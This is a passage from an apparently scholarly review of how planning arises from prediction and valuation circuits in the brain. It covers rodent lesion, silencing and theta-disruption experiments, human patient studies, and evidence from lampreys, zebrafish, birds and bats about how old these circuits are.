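| Left corridor | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0 |
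| Right corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

To choose a corridor, the rat multiplies the entries in each row by the rooms' current values and adds up the results. A planner instead values each corridor by the best room it could reach from there.

| Situation | Worth of food, side and water rooms | Successor values, left and right | Planner's values, left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 10, 0, 2 | 8.1 and 1.8 | 9 and 1.8 |
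| Thirsty | 1, 0, 10 | 0.81 and 9 | 0.9 and 9 |
| Hungry, and has seen the food moved to the side room | 0, 10, 2 | 0.9 and 1.8 | 9 and 1.8 |

The weighted sum gives the right values when the rat is thirsty but not when the food has moved, because the table of visits still reflects the rat's habit of ignoring the side room. The left corridor would regain its value only after the rat changed that habit and then relearned the table.

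A brain could calculate the sum with a simple circuit. Hippocampal cells could fire in proportion to the entries in a row, and the strength of each cell's connection to a striatal neuron could reflect the reward at the place the cell represents. The striatal neuron's total input would then be the value. To cope with thirst, the brain would also need either a way to adjust the connections or separate striatal neurons for food and water. An animal that already had a predictive map for finding its way and a striatum for learning about rewards could have gained much of the flexibility of planning from one set of connections between them. This would be only a step towards planning, because the animal would not be comparing freshly predicted outcomes.

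### Simulating the journey

*Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* (Stoianov, Pennartz and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that looks ahead step by step. One component, representing the hippocampus, predicts where each action will lead. Another, representing the ventral striatum, estimates the reward at each place. Before moving, the simulated rat can predict a sequence of places with the first component and evaluate them with the second. These sequences get shorter as the rat becomes more certain of its choice, and longer when rewards change.

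The model navigated a maze of three rooms, each with three places where a light could signal a reward. The researchers compared versions that used sweeps to choose actions, to learn about rewards, to do both, or not at all. In the first phase of training, the version that used sweeps for both succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The success rate was 62 per cent with sweeps used only to choose, 39 per cent with sweeps used only to learn, and 36 per cent with no sweeps.

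All four versions had both a predictor and a valuer, so most of the improvement came from using them together at the moment of choice, as we would expect from the linkage claim. But the researchers designed the components and the sweeps, so the result shows that such a link is useful, not that rats have one. The model's performance also depends far more on sweeps for choosing than for learning, whereas the clearest recordings of joint hippocampal and striatal activity come from periods of rest.

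The model's predictor and valuer are separate components, but they develop together, which also counts against a clean separation of parts. The model has to learn which locations to treat as distinct states, and it keeps only the distinctions that help it predict both movements and rewards.

### Value inside the map

In real animals, too, reward affects the hippocampal map. *Place field assembly distribution encodes preferred locations* reports that place fields cluster towards rewarded locations. It also reports, from manipulating a midbrain dopamine region, that activity in this region directs the clustering. In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) moved a hidden reward in a virtual environment and found that some hippocampal cells kept firing at the same position relative to the reward.

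The change can also continue for weeks. Petrova described an experiment in which reward signals in the mouse hippocampus came to precede the reward. In that study, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues trained seven mice to touch a lit square on a screen, wait a few seconds, and then touch the square on the other side. A correct choice earned milkshake at the opposite end of the box. The researchers tracked 1,814 neurons across sessions, of which 225 responded to the reward. In 47 of these 225, or 21 per cent, the response moved earlier from session to session, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. More than half of those 47 eventually responded during the run to the milkshake or when the mouse touched the screen. Over the same period, the number of cells responding to the reward itself fell.

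Dopamine responses move from a reward to the cue that predicts it in much the same way. Yaghoubi and colleagues therefore simulated place cells whose preferred locations shift to reduce the reward prediction error. The cells moved back from the reward towards the screen along with the error, but only when the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, was above 0.1. The successor representation also produces a backward shift, but it tends to keep or increase the number of cells at the reward, whereas in the mice that number fell.

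These signals show that the hippocampus can carry information about an expected reward. They don't show that a mouse compares two expected rewards, because the responses occurred around the time the mouse touched the screen or afterwards. The signals could help the mouse learn which events lead to milkshake without affecting the choice in progress. Still, they undermine the idea that the adult hippocampus supplies a map with no information about reward, which other regions then evaluate.

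Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, make a proposal that fits the assembly hypothesis more closely. They suggest that the nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum, originally helped to trigger innate responses to significant stimuli, such as turning towards, approaching or avoiding them. In their account, when the prefrontal cortex expanded in mammals and could represent more goals, the accumbens came to assign value to those goals as well. That would be exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense.

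In this account, the accumbens combines value information from the amygdala, which links stimuli to rewards and threats, and from the hippocampus, which signals novelty. It then helps select a goal in the prefrontal cortex, and that goal activates an action that leads to it. The animal therefore decides what it wants before it considers how to get it, instead of imagining each action and scoring the result. In a competing theory that Mannella and colleagues discuss, the dorsomedial striatum selects goals and the accumbens regulates how vigorously the animal acts. If that theory is right, the accumbens may have kept something close to its original job, and planning would have had to get its values from somewhere else.

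## Interventions on the circuits: which parts planning needs

A brain region can carry a signal that the animal never uses, so recordings cannot show which regions planning needs. Researchers therefore damage a region, silence it temporarily or stimulate it, then test whether the animal still plans. A lesion is permanent, so if it is made before training, a bad choice in the test may only mean that the animal never learned what it needed to know. Muscimol, a drug that silences neurons around the injection site for some hours, lets experimenters train the animal normally and silence the region only during the test. Light can switch genetically altered neurons on or off fast enough to affect a single run through a maze.

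### Habit without planning, and planning without habit

The clearest results come from rats pressing levers. Researchers in Cardiff used a toxin to destroy part of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobe, before training the rats. Ten rats lost the prelimbic cortex, seven lost the infralimbic cortex just below it, and ten controls had the same operation without the toxin. Each rat then learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution, in two boxes that it could tell apart. By the end of training, it had earned about 500 rewards from one lever and 50 from the other. The researchers gave it free access to one of the rewards for an hour, so that it wanted that reward less, and then counted its presses while the levers delivered nothing.

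| Rats | Lever that had given 50 rewards | Lever that had given 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | Pressed less if its reward had lost value | Pressed regardless of value |
| Prelimbic damage | Pressed regardless of value | Pressed regardless of value |
| Infralimbic damage | Pressed less if its reward had lost value | Pressed less if its reward had lost value |

All three groups pressed at similar rates during training, about 15 times a minute on the practised lever and 8 on the other, so the damage had not made some rats weak or slow to learn. Infralimbic damage had the opposite effect to prelimbic damage, which rules out the explanation that responding to devaluation is difficult and any frontal damage would impair it. The groups were small, though, and the test of whether the lesions changed the effect of training only narrowly reached significance.

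In experiments reported in 2004 and 2005, Henry Yin and colleagues found that damage to the dorsomedial striatum impairs planning, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum impairs habit. The dorsolateral striatum may also contribute to planning, since other experiments suggest that it is involved in the early learning of actions and in adjusting an action already under way.

In the Cardiff experiment, infralimbic damage came before training, so there was no established habit to remove. The damage therefore preserved goal-directed control, although people sometimes say it restores that control. The rats may have formed a habit that could not take over, or they may never have formed one. Either way, after 500 rewards they could still act on what they knew about the lever and its reward.

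Prelimbic damage is harder to interpret, because a rat can look habitual when any step of planning fails, from learning which lever brings pellets to acting on what they are now worth. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, report that rats need the region only for a time. A temporary role fits better with learning what each lever produces than with comparing outcomes at every choice, since a rat should need to make those comparisons for as long as it goes on planning.

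### Planning with a damaged hippocampus

In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody injected muscimol into either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, in separate sessions, of rats that had learned the two-step task. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that models fitted to the rats' choices showed less model-based control after either injection. Unlike people, the rats had shown no sign of model-free learning in this task, perhaps because they had practised it for so long.

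The rats' long practice is also a weakness, because they could have learned a fixed rule instead of planning. Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* that such a rule might also need the hippocampus, for example to infer which port is currently the good one.

Instead, they tested people, who can do the two-step task without weeks of training. Their 19 patients had had the front of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. The surgery removed an average of 54 per cent of the hippocampus in patients who had the operation on the left side and 63 per cent in those who had it on the right. The patients and 19 healthy people of similar age and IQ did 200 trials, with a story about spaceships and planets in place of abstract symbols.

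The healthy group used a fairly even mix of model-based and model-free control, while the patients leaned towards model-free control. The difference was modest (p = 0.043). A fuller model that included all earlier rewards, not just the last one, gave a similar result. It also showed stronger model-free learning in the patients than in the healthy group. This suggests that surgery did not merely make the patients' choices more erratic, since that should have weakened both kinds of control.

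The same people also had to remember where objects belonged in a virtual arena with a wall around it and a traffic cone inside. The cone moved from time to time, and some objects moved with it while others kept their place relative to the wall. Just after a move, the patients made larger errors than the healthy group when measured against the object's location based on the wall, but not when measured against its location based on the cone. Healthy people who were better at using the wall also planned more in the two-step task, even after controlling for IQ. This relationship was weaker in the patients.

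Vikbladh and colleagues infer that planning and memory for places share a mechanism in the temporal lobe. The same damage impaired both abilities, which is stronger evidence than recordings can give that prediction circuits have uses besides planning. It is less clear which structure is responsible. Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less, even after accounting for total lesion size, but the amount lost on the left had no detectable effect. The surgery also removed neighbouring cortex and part of the amygdala, and patients with more damage to one of these structures tended to have more damage to the others. The amygdala carries information about value, so the operation may have damaged a valuation circuit as well as a predictive one. Years of epilepsy could also have affected the rest of the brain.

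### Why devaluation can survive

In experiments from 2000 and 2002 that Vikbladh and colleagues cite, damage to the hippocampus had almost no effect on rats' performance in the devaluation test. If planning needs the hippocampus, these rats should have failed. Bradfield, Leung and colleagues, in *Goal-directed actions transiently depend on dorsal hippocampus*, noticed that the rats had trained for several days on levers whose effects never changed, and suspected that rats need the hippocampus only at the beginning of training.

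Rats spent a single day learning that one lever now gave pellets and the other sugar. The next day they ate their fill of one food, then could choose between the levers, neither of which delivered anything. Rats injected with harmless salt water in the dorsal hippocampus preferred the lever for the food they still wanted. Rats injected there with muscimol showed no preference, whether the injection came before training or before the test.

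Bradfield and colleagues then switched to a method in which a virus gives neurons an artificial receptor and a later drug injection silences them. Silencing the part of the hippocampus called CA1 abolished the preference, while silencing the neighbouring CA2 did not, though each group had only six rats. After four or five more days of training, silencing CA1 made no difference. In another experiment, waiting had the same effect as more training. With the hippocampus silenced, rats that had trained for one or two days failed a test the next day but passed one a week later.

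Changing the box had the same effect as silencing the hippocampus. Rats with one day of training on the two foods lost their preference when the test took place in a different but familiar box. Rats with six days of training kept it, as did rats that waited a week before the test. So a rat's knowledge of what a lever does seems to depend at first on a memory of where it learned this, and the hippocampus may supply that memory.

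Bradfield and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus stores the new memory and that other regions, possibly in the frontal cortex, take over within about a week. However, some rats passed the test after a week even though their hippocampus had been silenced during training, when it should have been storing the memory. Perhaps the silencing was incomplete, or perhaps other regions learn about the levers on their own but need several days before they can guide a choice. The researchers leave open whether the rats that failed had lost the memory of what each lever produced or the ability to use that memory to choose.

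A rat can choose between two levers based on the current value of their outcomes while its hippocampus is inactive, so at least one other region can hold the world model for this kind of choice. The hippocampus seems to be a fast learner, and other predictors can eventually work without it.

### New routes to an old goal

Lever tasks require an animal to predict only one step ahead and don't require it to know a layout, so navigation should depend more heavily on the hippocampus than they do. Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, where hippocampal sequences represented positions ahead of rats on their way home, is a natural place to test this.

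*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* tested whether rats need those sequences. After eight training sessions on a version of the task, 28 rats received the drug muscimol in the dorsal hippocampus in one session and a harmless injection in another. Separate recordings indicated that the drug would have stopped neurons from firing throughout the dorsal and intermediate hippocampus. The researchers reasoned that if the rats used replay to work out the route home, they should take much longer paths after receiving the drug. But the drug did not substantially change the length of their paths.

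This weakens the case that the rats used the sequences in the arena to plan. The sequences may still have helped in ways that path length does not measure. An open floor is also an easy test, because a rat that knows roughly which way home is can set off in that direction without comparing routes. Silencing the hippocampus while rats run a maze whose walkways have just changed would be more informative.

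People show a similar pattern. *Combining patient-lesion and big data approaches to reveal hippocampal contributions* (Pishdadian, Coutrot and colleagues, 2024) compared people with amnesia from hippocampal damage with more than 17,000 other players of *Sea Hero Quest*, a video game about steering a boat. The people with amnesia could find their way when a level did not require forming new memories. *Transient DREADD Manipulation of the Dorsal Dentate Gyrus in Rats* (Lim, Souiki and colleagues, 2025) found that interfering with one of the hippocampus's input areas impaired rats' initial learning of which places lead to which outcomes. In all these cases, the hippocampus matters most while the information is new.

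### Fewer pauses at the junction

If vicarious trial and error (VTE) is a sign that a rat is using its hippocampus, damaging the hippocampus should change VTE. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, destroyed the hippocampus in rats that had to find a reward each time it moved. These rats chose less accurately. Undamaged rats looked back and forth more before they had found the reward than afterwards, as Tolman would have expected. According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, the damaged rats did less of this early looking.

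The hippocampus may matter less when the rat can see the answer. Hu and Amsel had reported that rats with hippocampal damage also showed less VTE when they had to tell two visual cues apart, but Bett and colleagues' results from a similar task conflict with this finding. In *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats*, Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues found that muscimol changed VTE only when they injected it into the dorsal hippocampus, where researchers have made most place cell recordings.

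Brandy Schmidt, Anneke Duin and David Redish reported in 2019 that silencing the medial prefrontal cortex in rats reduced the pauses (VTE) and impaired the hippocampal theta sequences that accompany them. The quality of the hippocampus's predictions therefore depends partly on prefrontal activity, so the prefrontal cortex does more than evaluate them. It may supply the steering signal that goal-directed sweeps need. The impaired sequences may instead be a side effect, because a rat that pauses less moves through the junction differently, and theta activity varies with movement.

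### Disturbing ripples and theta

Silencing the whole hippocampus stops place-cell firing, theta sweeps and replay together. To test them separately, experimenters have to intervene at particular moments. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted sharp-wave ripples while rats were awake and standing still, and the rats learned a spatial alternation task less well. In 2019, Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues made ripples last longer, and rats learned this kind of task better. The second result strengthens the first, because merely disturbing the brain would be unlikely to improve learning.

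Both experiments concern learning. A rat with longer ripples might store the layout better, assign better values to the arms or plan better at the next choice. Any of these would improve its learning curve. Neither team reported what happened to theta sequences, so changes in those could also have contributed.

In *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2026) did the complementary experiment. They used a virus to make certain neurons sensitive to light in the medial septum, a region that helps pace the theta rhythm. A computer tracked the rat's theta rhythm and flashed the light at one phase of each cycle, when place cells normally fire least. The extra spikes at that phase disrupted the rhythm, and theta power fell within about 200 milliseconds. The light came on only while the rat was running, and only in the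 first and last thirds of each session. The virus and the light both reached the right place in six rats, and another four, in which one or the other missed, served as controls.

Individual place cells still fired in their usual locations, but the order in which they fired within a theta cycle broke down. Replay during pauses did not change in frequency, length or content. The rats also ran as fast as before.

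Some of the animals learned a W-shaped track. In the harder part of the task, they had to remember a recent visit and choose accordingly, while the simpler part was to follow a path that did not depend on that memory. Disrupting theta on about two thirds of trials severely impaired learning of the harder part but not the simpler one. The journal *eLife* called the study important but judged the evidence incomplete, mostly because of limited analyses and gaps in the description of some procedures.

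In 2023 Liu and colleagues disrupted theta sequences by driving inhibitory neurons in the entorhinal cortex, and later replay deteriorated too. Their rats had trouble learning efficient routes, but either disruption could have been the cause. Joshi and colleagues' later experiment shows that rats with normal replay can still learn badly if the timing of place cells during running is wrong.

The disruption experiment does not show that theta sweeps choose the arm. The harder part of the task requires a rat to remember where it has just been, so disrupting theta timing could have damaged that memory, or the formation of new memories, before the rat compared the arms. In other studies, cooling the septum to slow theta, forcing the rhythm to run too fast, or scrambling it impaired rodents' performance on tasks they had already learned. Theta disruption therefore affects more than learning, but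 it may still act only by impairing memory. A cleaner test would disrupt the rhythm only at the junction, in animals that knew the maze well and had just lost their appetite for the reward at the end of one arm.

Stout, George and colleagues (2024), in *Using synchronized brain rhythms to bias memory-guided decisions*, intervened more gently on the connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Eight rats earned food in a T-shaped maze by alternating between the arms, and waited behind a door before each choice. On some trials, a computer opened the door when the theta rhythms of the two regions were unusually well synchronised. The rats chose correctly more often on these trials than on trials with the same waiting time where the door opened regardless of synchrony (p = 0.025). When the door opened during unusually weak synchrony, they did no worse than usual.

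Strong synchrony seems to help, though rats can do the task without it. The researchers selected moments when synchrony was naturally high rather than creating it, so another factor, such as alertness, might have raised both synchrony and accuracy. They found no difference in the rats' movement that would explain the effect. Choices were also better during strong synchrony in a task that did not depend on working memory, so the benefit may not be specific to remembering the last arm.

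### Can valuation fail while prediction survives?

Most of these interventions affect the predictive side of planning. Damage to the valuation side should cause the opposite problem, leaving an animal able to foresee what will happen but unable to tell which outcome is better, though researchers have not found a case that clear-cut.

Imaging studies suggest that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex holds the combined value that guides choice, which makes it a good region to study. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* tested 30 people with damage there, 19 with damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people on Four-in-a-Row, a board game in which players try to line up four pieces. Those with ventromedial damage played worse. Their moves suggested that they looked less far ahead and tended to overlook relevant features of the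 board. Both problems involve search at least as much as valuation. But faulty valuation could itself cut the search short, because a person who cannot tell good positions from bad ones may have no reason to follow a line of play further. The results do not show whether the search problem or the valuation problem came first.

The same people also did the two-step task, and the groups did not differ. But the healthy people showed no sign of model-based planning in it either, so the task could not have revealed a loss.

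In rats, the orbitofrontal cortex has been equally hard to classify. The silencing experiment by Miller and colleagues linked its value signals to learning rather than to choice. In another experiment, silencing the region impaired rats' learning of which particular reward a cue predicted, but did not disrupt model-based learning in general. This impairment affected the rats' world model rather than the value they placed on outcomes.

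The evidence that these processes are separable is therefore uneven. Some interventions separate planning from habit, and others separate one predictive process from another, but none has yet removed the ability to evaluate an imagined outcome while leaving the ability to imagine it intact.

An experimenter could try to separate prediction from valuation by silencing reward cells like those van der Meer and Redish recorded in the ventral striatum. The experimenter would silence the cells with light only while the rat paused at the last junction, and would record from the hippocampus at the same time. If the two parts are separable, sweeps into both arms should continue, but the rat's first choice should no longer reflect a change in what the food is worth. The rat should still eat the food and learn from it, because the cells would be working normally when the rat got the food. If the sweeps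 deteriorated every time the striatal cells were silenced, as they do when the prefrontal cortex is silenced, it would be more plausible that prediction and valuation form a single system.

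## Comparisons between species: which parts came first

The assembly hypothesis requires prediction and valuation circuits to be older than planning, and the evidence for their age comes from comparing living species. Silencing a rat's hippocampus shows what the hippocampus does for that rat, but not what it did for the rat's distant ancestors. Fossils can preserve the rough outline of a brain or the direction an animal travelled, but not whether the animal compared two routes before setting off.

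### How to date a circuit

If lampreys and mammals both inherited a structure from their last common ancestor, the structure is at least as old as that ancestor. Fossils and molecular clocks help to date the ancestor. Molecular clocks use the genetic differences that have built up between two lineages to estimate how long ago they separated. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) uses both kinds of date in a family tree that runs from the first animals to humans.

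| Group compared with mammals | Age of the last common ancestor | Features reported in both |
|---|---|---|
| Lampreys | More than 500 million years | Basal ganglia with the same main pathways; dopamine neurons that supply the striatum |
| Bony fish, such as zebrafish | About 450 million years | Place cells; a forebrain region needed for learning places |
| Birds | More than 300 million years | Place cells; sharp-wave ripples; behaviour that looks like planning |

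Separate lineages can evolve similar structures independently, as birds and insects did with wings, so resemblance alone does not establish homology. Anatomists also check where a structure lies, which part of the embryo it grows from, what it connects to and which chemical signals it uses. Even a secure homology indicates only the age of the structure, not of its function. The bones of a bat's wing are homologous to those of a human hand, but the common ancestor of bats and humans did not fly.

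Missing features are harder to interpret. In lampreys and mammals, the lateral habenula, a small structure that helps signal bad outcomes, connects directly to the dopamine neurons. Researchers have not found this connection in teleosts, the group that includes most living fish. In *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement*, Pérez-Fernández, Barandela and Jiménez-López (2021) infer from the lampreys that the connection existed before the teleost and mammal lineages split, and that teleosts lost it. Without the lampreys, it could seem to have appeared after the split. An ability that seems to be missing in one group could also have been lost.

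### Proposed sequences

Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, proposes that model-free learning appeared in the first vertebrates, and that the ability to simulate actions before taking them appeared in the first mammals. In this account, early vertebrates had maps but did not use them to plan, which would have meant predicting and comparing the results of different choices. A fish could instead store a value for each place it might head for from where it was. If a current pushed it off course, it would still arrive, because it would be steering towards a place instead of repeating fixed movements.

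Bennett suggests that the neocortex let early mammals imagine places and events. When a mammal was unsure which way to go, the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobe, would halt its movement and prompt the hippocampus to run through possible paths. The basal ganglia would respond to an imagined outcome much as they would to a real one. This is very close to the assembly hypothesis, since it connects an old map (the hippocampus) and an old evaluator (the basal ganglia) in a new way. Bennett calls the scheme a first approximation and offers the mechanism as a hypothesis.

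Bennett also argues that an animal could pass a devaluation test without planning if it stored separate values for different bodily states, such as one for pressing a lever when hungry and another for pressing it when full. But such an animal would need to have tried the action in each state. The thirsty rat in the two-armed maze had only run it when hungry, so it would have no stored values for thirst. Bennett's argument therefore applies only to animals that have practised in both states, not to stricter tests in which the change is new.

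Buzsáki and Tingley (2023), in *Cognition from the Body-Brain Partnership*, start from the regulation of the body. An early vertebrate could have managed well by swimming when it was short of energy and resting otherwise, without sensing anything outside itself. As bodies became more complicated, circuits that could predict the body's future states became useful. They propose that evolution reused these circuits for exploring the environment, and that memory and planning arose when the same circuits could run without moving the body.

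Buzsáki and Tingley's main evidence is that the hippocampus still helps to regulate the body as well as to navigate. The same hippocampal neurons send branches to the cortex and to small regions deeper in the brain that help to control hormones and organs. The cortex can respond to the detailed content of a sharp-wave ripple, while the deeper regions respond mostly to how many neurons fire together. Buzsáki and Tingley report that ripples lower glucose levels. They also note that ripples occur in the counterparts of the hippocampus in lizards and fish, which have little cortex to receive them, so ripples are probably older than the neocortex. The order of the earlier steps is much less certain, because fish and lizards also navigate, and a circuit that now serves both functions could have begun with either.

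Cisek treats all behaviour as feedback control. Hunger leads to eating, which reduces hunger, and a threat leads to escape, which removes the threat. In this account, evolution extended such loops "further and further into the world". Early vertebrates used one part of the forebrain to exploit nearby food and another, the precursor of the hippocampus, to search further away. This precursor learned gradients, such as plumes of odour, that led to richer feeding grounds.

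Of the three accounts, this one is the least favourable to the assembly hypothesis, because the ancestor of the hippocampus would have guided animals towards valuable places from the beginning, as the rival view supposes, and would never have been a neutral map. However, an animal can follow an odour without comparing predicted outcomes, so planning could still have come much later.

### Value signals in lampreys

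Lampreys are jawless fish from one of the two oldest lineages of living vertebrates. According to Pérez-Fernández and colleagues, they have all the components of the mammalian basal ganglia. Dopamine excites the striatal neurons that release movements and quiets those that hold movements back. A lamprey has only about 600 dopamine neurons corresponding to those in the mammalian midbrain. When experimenters deplete its dopamine, it moves less, becomes rigid and reacts more slowly, much like a person with Parkinson's disease.

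The evidence for homology goes beyond a general likeness and includes connections, receptors, transmitters and embryonic development. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, a 2023 review, describes the basic circuit diagram as virtually identical in lampreys and mammals.

It is less clear what lamprey dopamine neurons signal. They respond more strongly to an expanding dot on a screen when it seems to approach faster, which shows that they track how striking an event is. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues infer from the habenula circuit that at least some of the machinery for reward signals was also present in the first vertebrates, but say that functional studies are still needed. These findings can be explained without assuming that lampreys compute the reward prediction errors that Schultz found in monkeys.

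A simpler link between dopamine and food seems to be even older. Cisek notes that in nearly all animals with nervous systems, dopamine reflects how much the animal has been eating. The animal stays where it is when dopamine is high and leaves to search for food when it is low. That the valuation circuits are very old is therefore the best-supported result in this field, although researchers have inferred some of the circuits' early functions from what they do in living mammals.

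### Place cells in fish

The history of maps is less certain, because biologists still disagree about which part of a fish's brain, if any, corresponds to the hippocampus. In goldfish, the leading candidate is the outer part of the upper forebrain. *Neural substrates involved in the cognitive information processing in teleost fish*, a 2021 review, reports that this region is the only part of the forebrain that is crucial for learning places.

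Until recently, researchers had not found clear place cells in any fish. Yang, Mammen and colleagues (2024), in *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon*, found them in zebrafish larvae about a week old. A microscope tracked each fish as it swam freely for 90 minutes in a chamber five centimetres long, and recorded activity across its whole brain. In seven fish, they identified cells whose activity depended on the fish's location, with an average of 1,081 per fish. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain, held 69 per cent of these cells but only 8 per cent of all the recorded neurons.

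Yang and colleagues could estimate a fish's position from these cells to within about 7 millimetres, compared with 15 millimetres for a baseline estimate. The cells largely kept their maps when the researchers turned off the lights or removed the landmarks, so they were not simply responding to what the fish saw. The researchers also found signs that the network was weakly organised in advance, which recalls the dispute over preplay.

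Goldfish may use a different code. In *Boundary vector cells in the goldfish central telencephalon encode spatial information*, Cohen, Vinepinsky and colleagues (2023) recorded cells whose firing fell off gradually with distance from a wall in a particular direction. Yang and colleagues tested for such cells in zebrafish and found that they made up less than 5 per cent of the cells that could have qualified. The results could differ because of species, age or recording site.

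The common ancestor of fish and mammals probably already had a forebrain map about 450 million years ago. This is the simplest explanation of the zebrafish result, but place cells are useful enough that they could have evolved twice. The zebrafish had no task in the chamber, so their map formed without choices or rewards.

Fish also have an older kind of prediction that has little to do with maps. Cisek describes how the cerebellum came to predict the sensations that an animal's own movements would cause. By subtracting these predictions from its sensory input, the animal could detect external events more clearly. A predictive circuit can therefore be useful even if the animal never uses it to compare future outcomes.

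### Ripples in birds and replay in bats

Like mammals, birds have place cells. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus*, a 2022 review, describes them in tufted titmice, zebra finches and barn owls. In titmice and finches they are most common in the front part of the hippocampus, a gradient similar to one in rodents. Titmice hide food and remember where they put it. In a seminar summary on the site World Wide, Hannah Payne reports that the titmouse hippocampus also produces sharp-wave ripples, and that spatial firing was weaker and less common in a bird that does not hide food.

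Recordings from chickadees, close relatives of titmice, hint at something more like looking ahead. The Transmitter's *Gazing at a location from afar activates place cells in chickadees* describes cells that fire when a bird looks at a distant site, and others whose activity predicts where it will look next. When a site had repeatedly provided a piece of sunflower seed, activity increased just before the bird looked there. A chickadee glancing between sites resembles a rat at a junction, but the recordings do not show that it compares what the sites are worth. It is also unclear whether the activity reflected expectation of the food or of the light that signalled it.

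Better evidence of sequences outside rodents comes from bats. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* (2025), Forli, Fan and colleagues recorded hippocampal activity in six Egyptian fruit bats as they flew around a room for food and rested between flights. They found 2,887 replays of flight paths, 71 per cent of which ran forwards. Replay coincided with sharp-wave ripples, as it does in rats.

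Only 11 per cent of the forward replays occurred close in both time and place to a take-off on the path they represented, so most do not look like preparation for the next flight. The bats did not simply replay their most frequent, most recent or most rewarded flights. Like the results from the eight-arm maze, these findings suggest that replay has uses beyond guiding an immediate choice, although a replay far from the flight in time or place could still help an animal learn values for later choices.

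The bats also showed sweeps ahead of their position while flying, but only 9 per cent of their flights had a detectable theta rhythm. The sweeps were synchronised with their wingbeats instead. Sweeps therefore do not require a theta rhythm, and its absence in another species is poor evidence that the species cannot look ahead.

Bats and rodents are both mammals, so comparing them cannot show whether replay is older than mammals. Birds, lizards and fish also have ripples, so replay could be older, but researchers would have to decode ordered paths from those ripples to show that replay occurs in these animals.

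### Did vision on land make planning pay?

Seeing further on land may explain why natural selection favoured connecting older circuits. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver argue that planning became worthwhile after vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago. An animal can see about 100 times further through air than through water. A fish may have only a second or so to react to a predator, while a land animal can see one early enough to consider several ways of escaping.

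They tested this idea with a simulated chase like the one in their work on arbitration between planning and habit. Before each step, the planning prey simulated its own moves and the predator's, covering up to 5,000 future states. This let it look about six moves ahead, but the shortest route to safety took fourteen.

In open water, prey that planned survived more often when they could see further. But their successful routes nearly always followed the edges, so prey that repeated those routes from habit did about as well at every visual range. On land, across 200 layouts, planning had a clear advantage only with moderate clutter, where prey could hide behind obstacles and change course as the predator moved. In the most varied layouts, planners that could see only one, three or five squares did no better than habitual prey with a long view.

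To relate these layouts to real habitats, they compared how unevenly the gaps between obstacles were spread. Some layouts fell into more than one group.

| Habitat that the layout resembled | Layouts | Survival with planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal water with few obstacles | 70 | No significant difference (p = 0.07) |
| Land | 139 | Higher with planning (p < 0.000000001) |
| Reefs, salt marshes and dense seagrass | 42 | No significant difference (p = 0.3) |

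Planning helped most in layouts that resembled savanna, with patches of cover among open ground. The result for coastal water was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so planning may still have a small benefit there.

The habitual prey in this comparison was unusually rigid, ignoring the predator once it had started a route. A model-free learner could instead store a separate value for each combination of its own position and the predator's, and change direction whenever the predator did. On a 15-by-15 grid, each layout would have about 50,000 combinations, so learning would be slow and often fatal. Even so, the simulation shows only that planning beats a fixed routine, not that it beats every kind of model-free control.

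Mugan and MacIver also gave the prey a complete map and an accurate model of the predator, so they were testing when planning helps an animal that already has a world model. This fits the assembly hypothesis, which supposes that the map came first, but the simulation cannot confirm that order because the prey started with the map.

The timing is also a problem for the idea that long-range vision on land started planning. Bennett places the first simulations in early mammals, but Cisek says these animals became nocturnal, so they could not have relied on seeing far in daylight. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning began in calmer situations, such as finding paths by smell through a new territory where the dens and insect nests did not move. Long-range vision would then have favoured a faster kind of planning against moving predators and prey. If so, vision on land helps explain why planning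 became more elaborate, but not how it started.

### Can associative learning explain the ravens?

The main evidence for planning outside mammals is the apparent foresight of corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays. Kabadayi and Osvath reported in 2017 that ravens could choose an object they would need later. The birds first learned to get good food by putting a stone into an apparatus or handing a bottle cap to a person. They then chose between the useful object and several useless ones, sometimes with a small piece of food also on offer. They could use the object only after a delay, usually 15 minutes but 17 hours in one experiment. Mulcahy and Call had done a similar experiment with orangutans and bonobos in 2006.

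Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments with a learner that does not imagine the future. It stores a value v for each action towards an object and a value w for each object or situation. After an action leads to a new situation, it updates both:

v ← v + α(u′ + w′ − v)

w ← w + α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, and w′ is the learned value of the next situation. The w′ term lets value spread backwards along a chain of events, as in the model-free rule.

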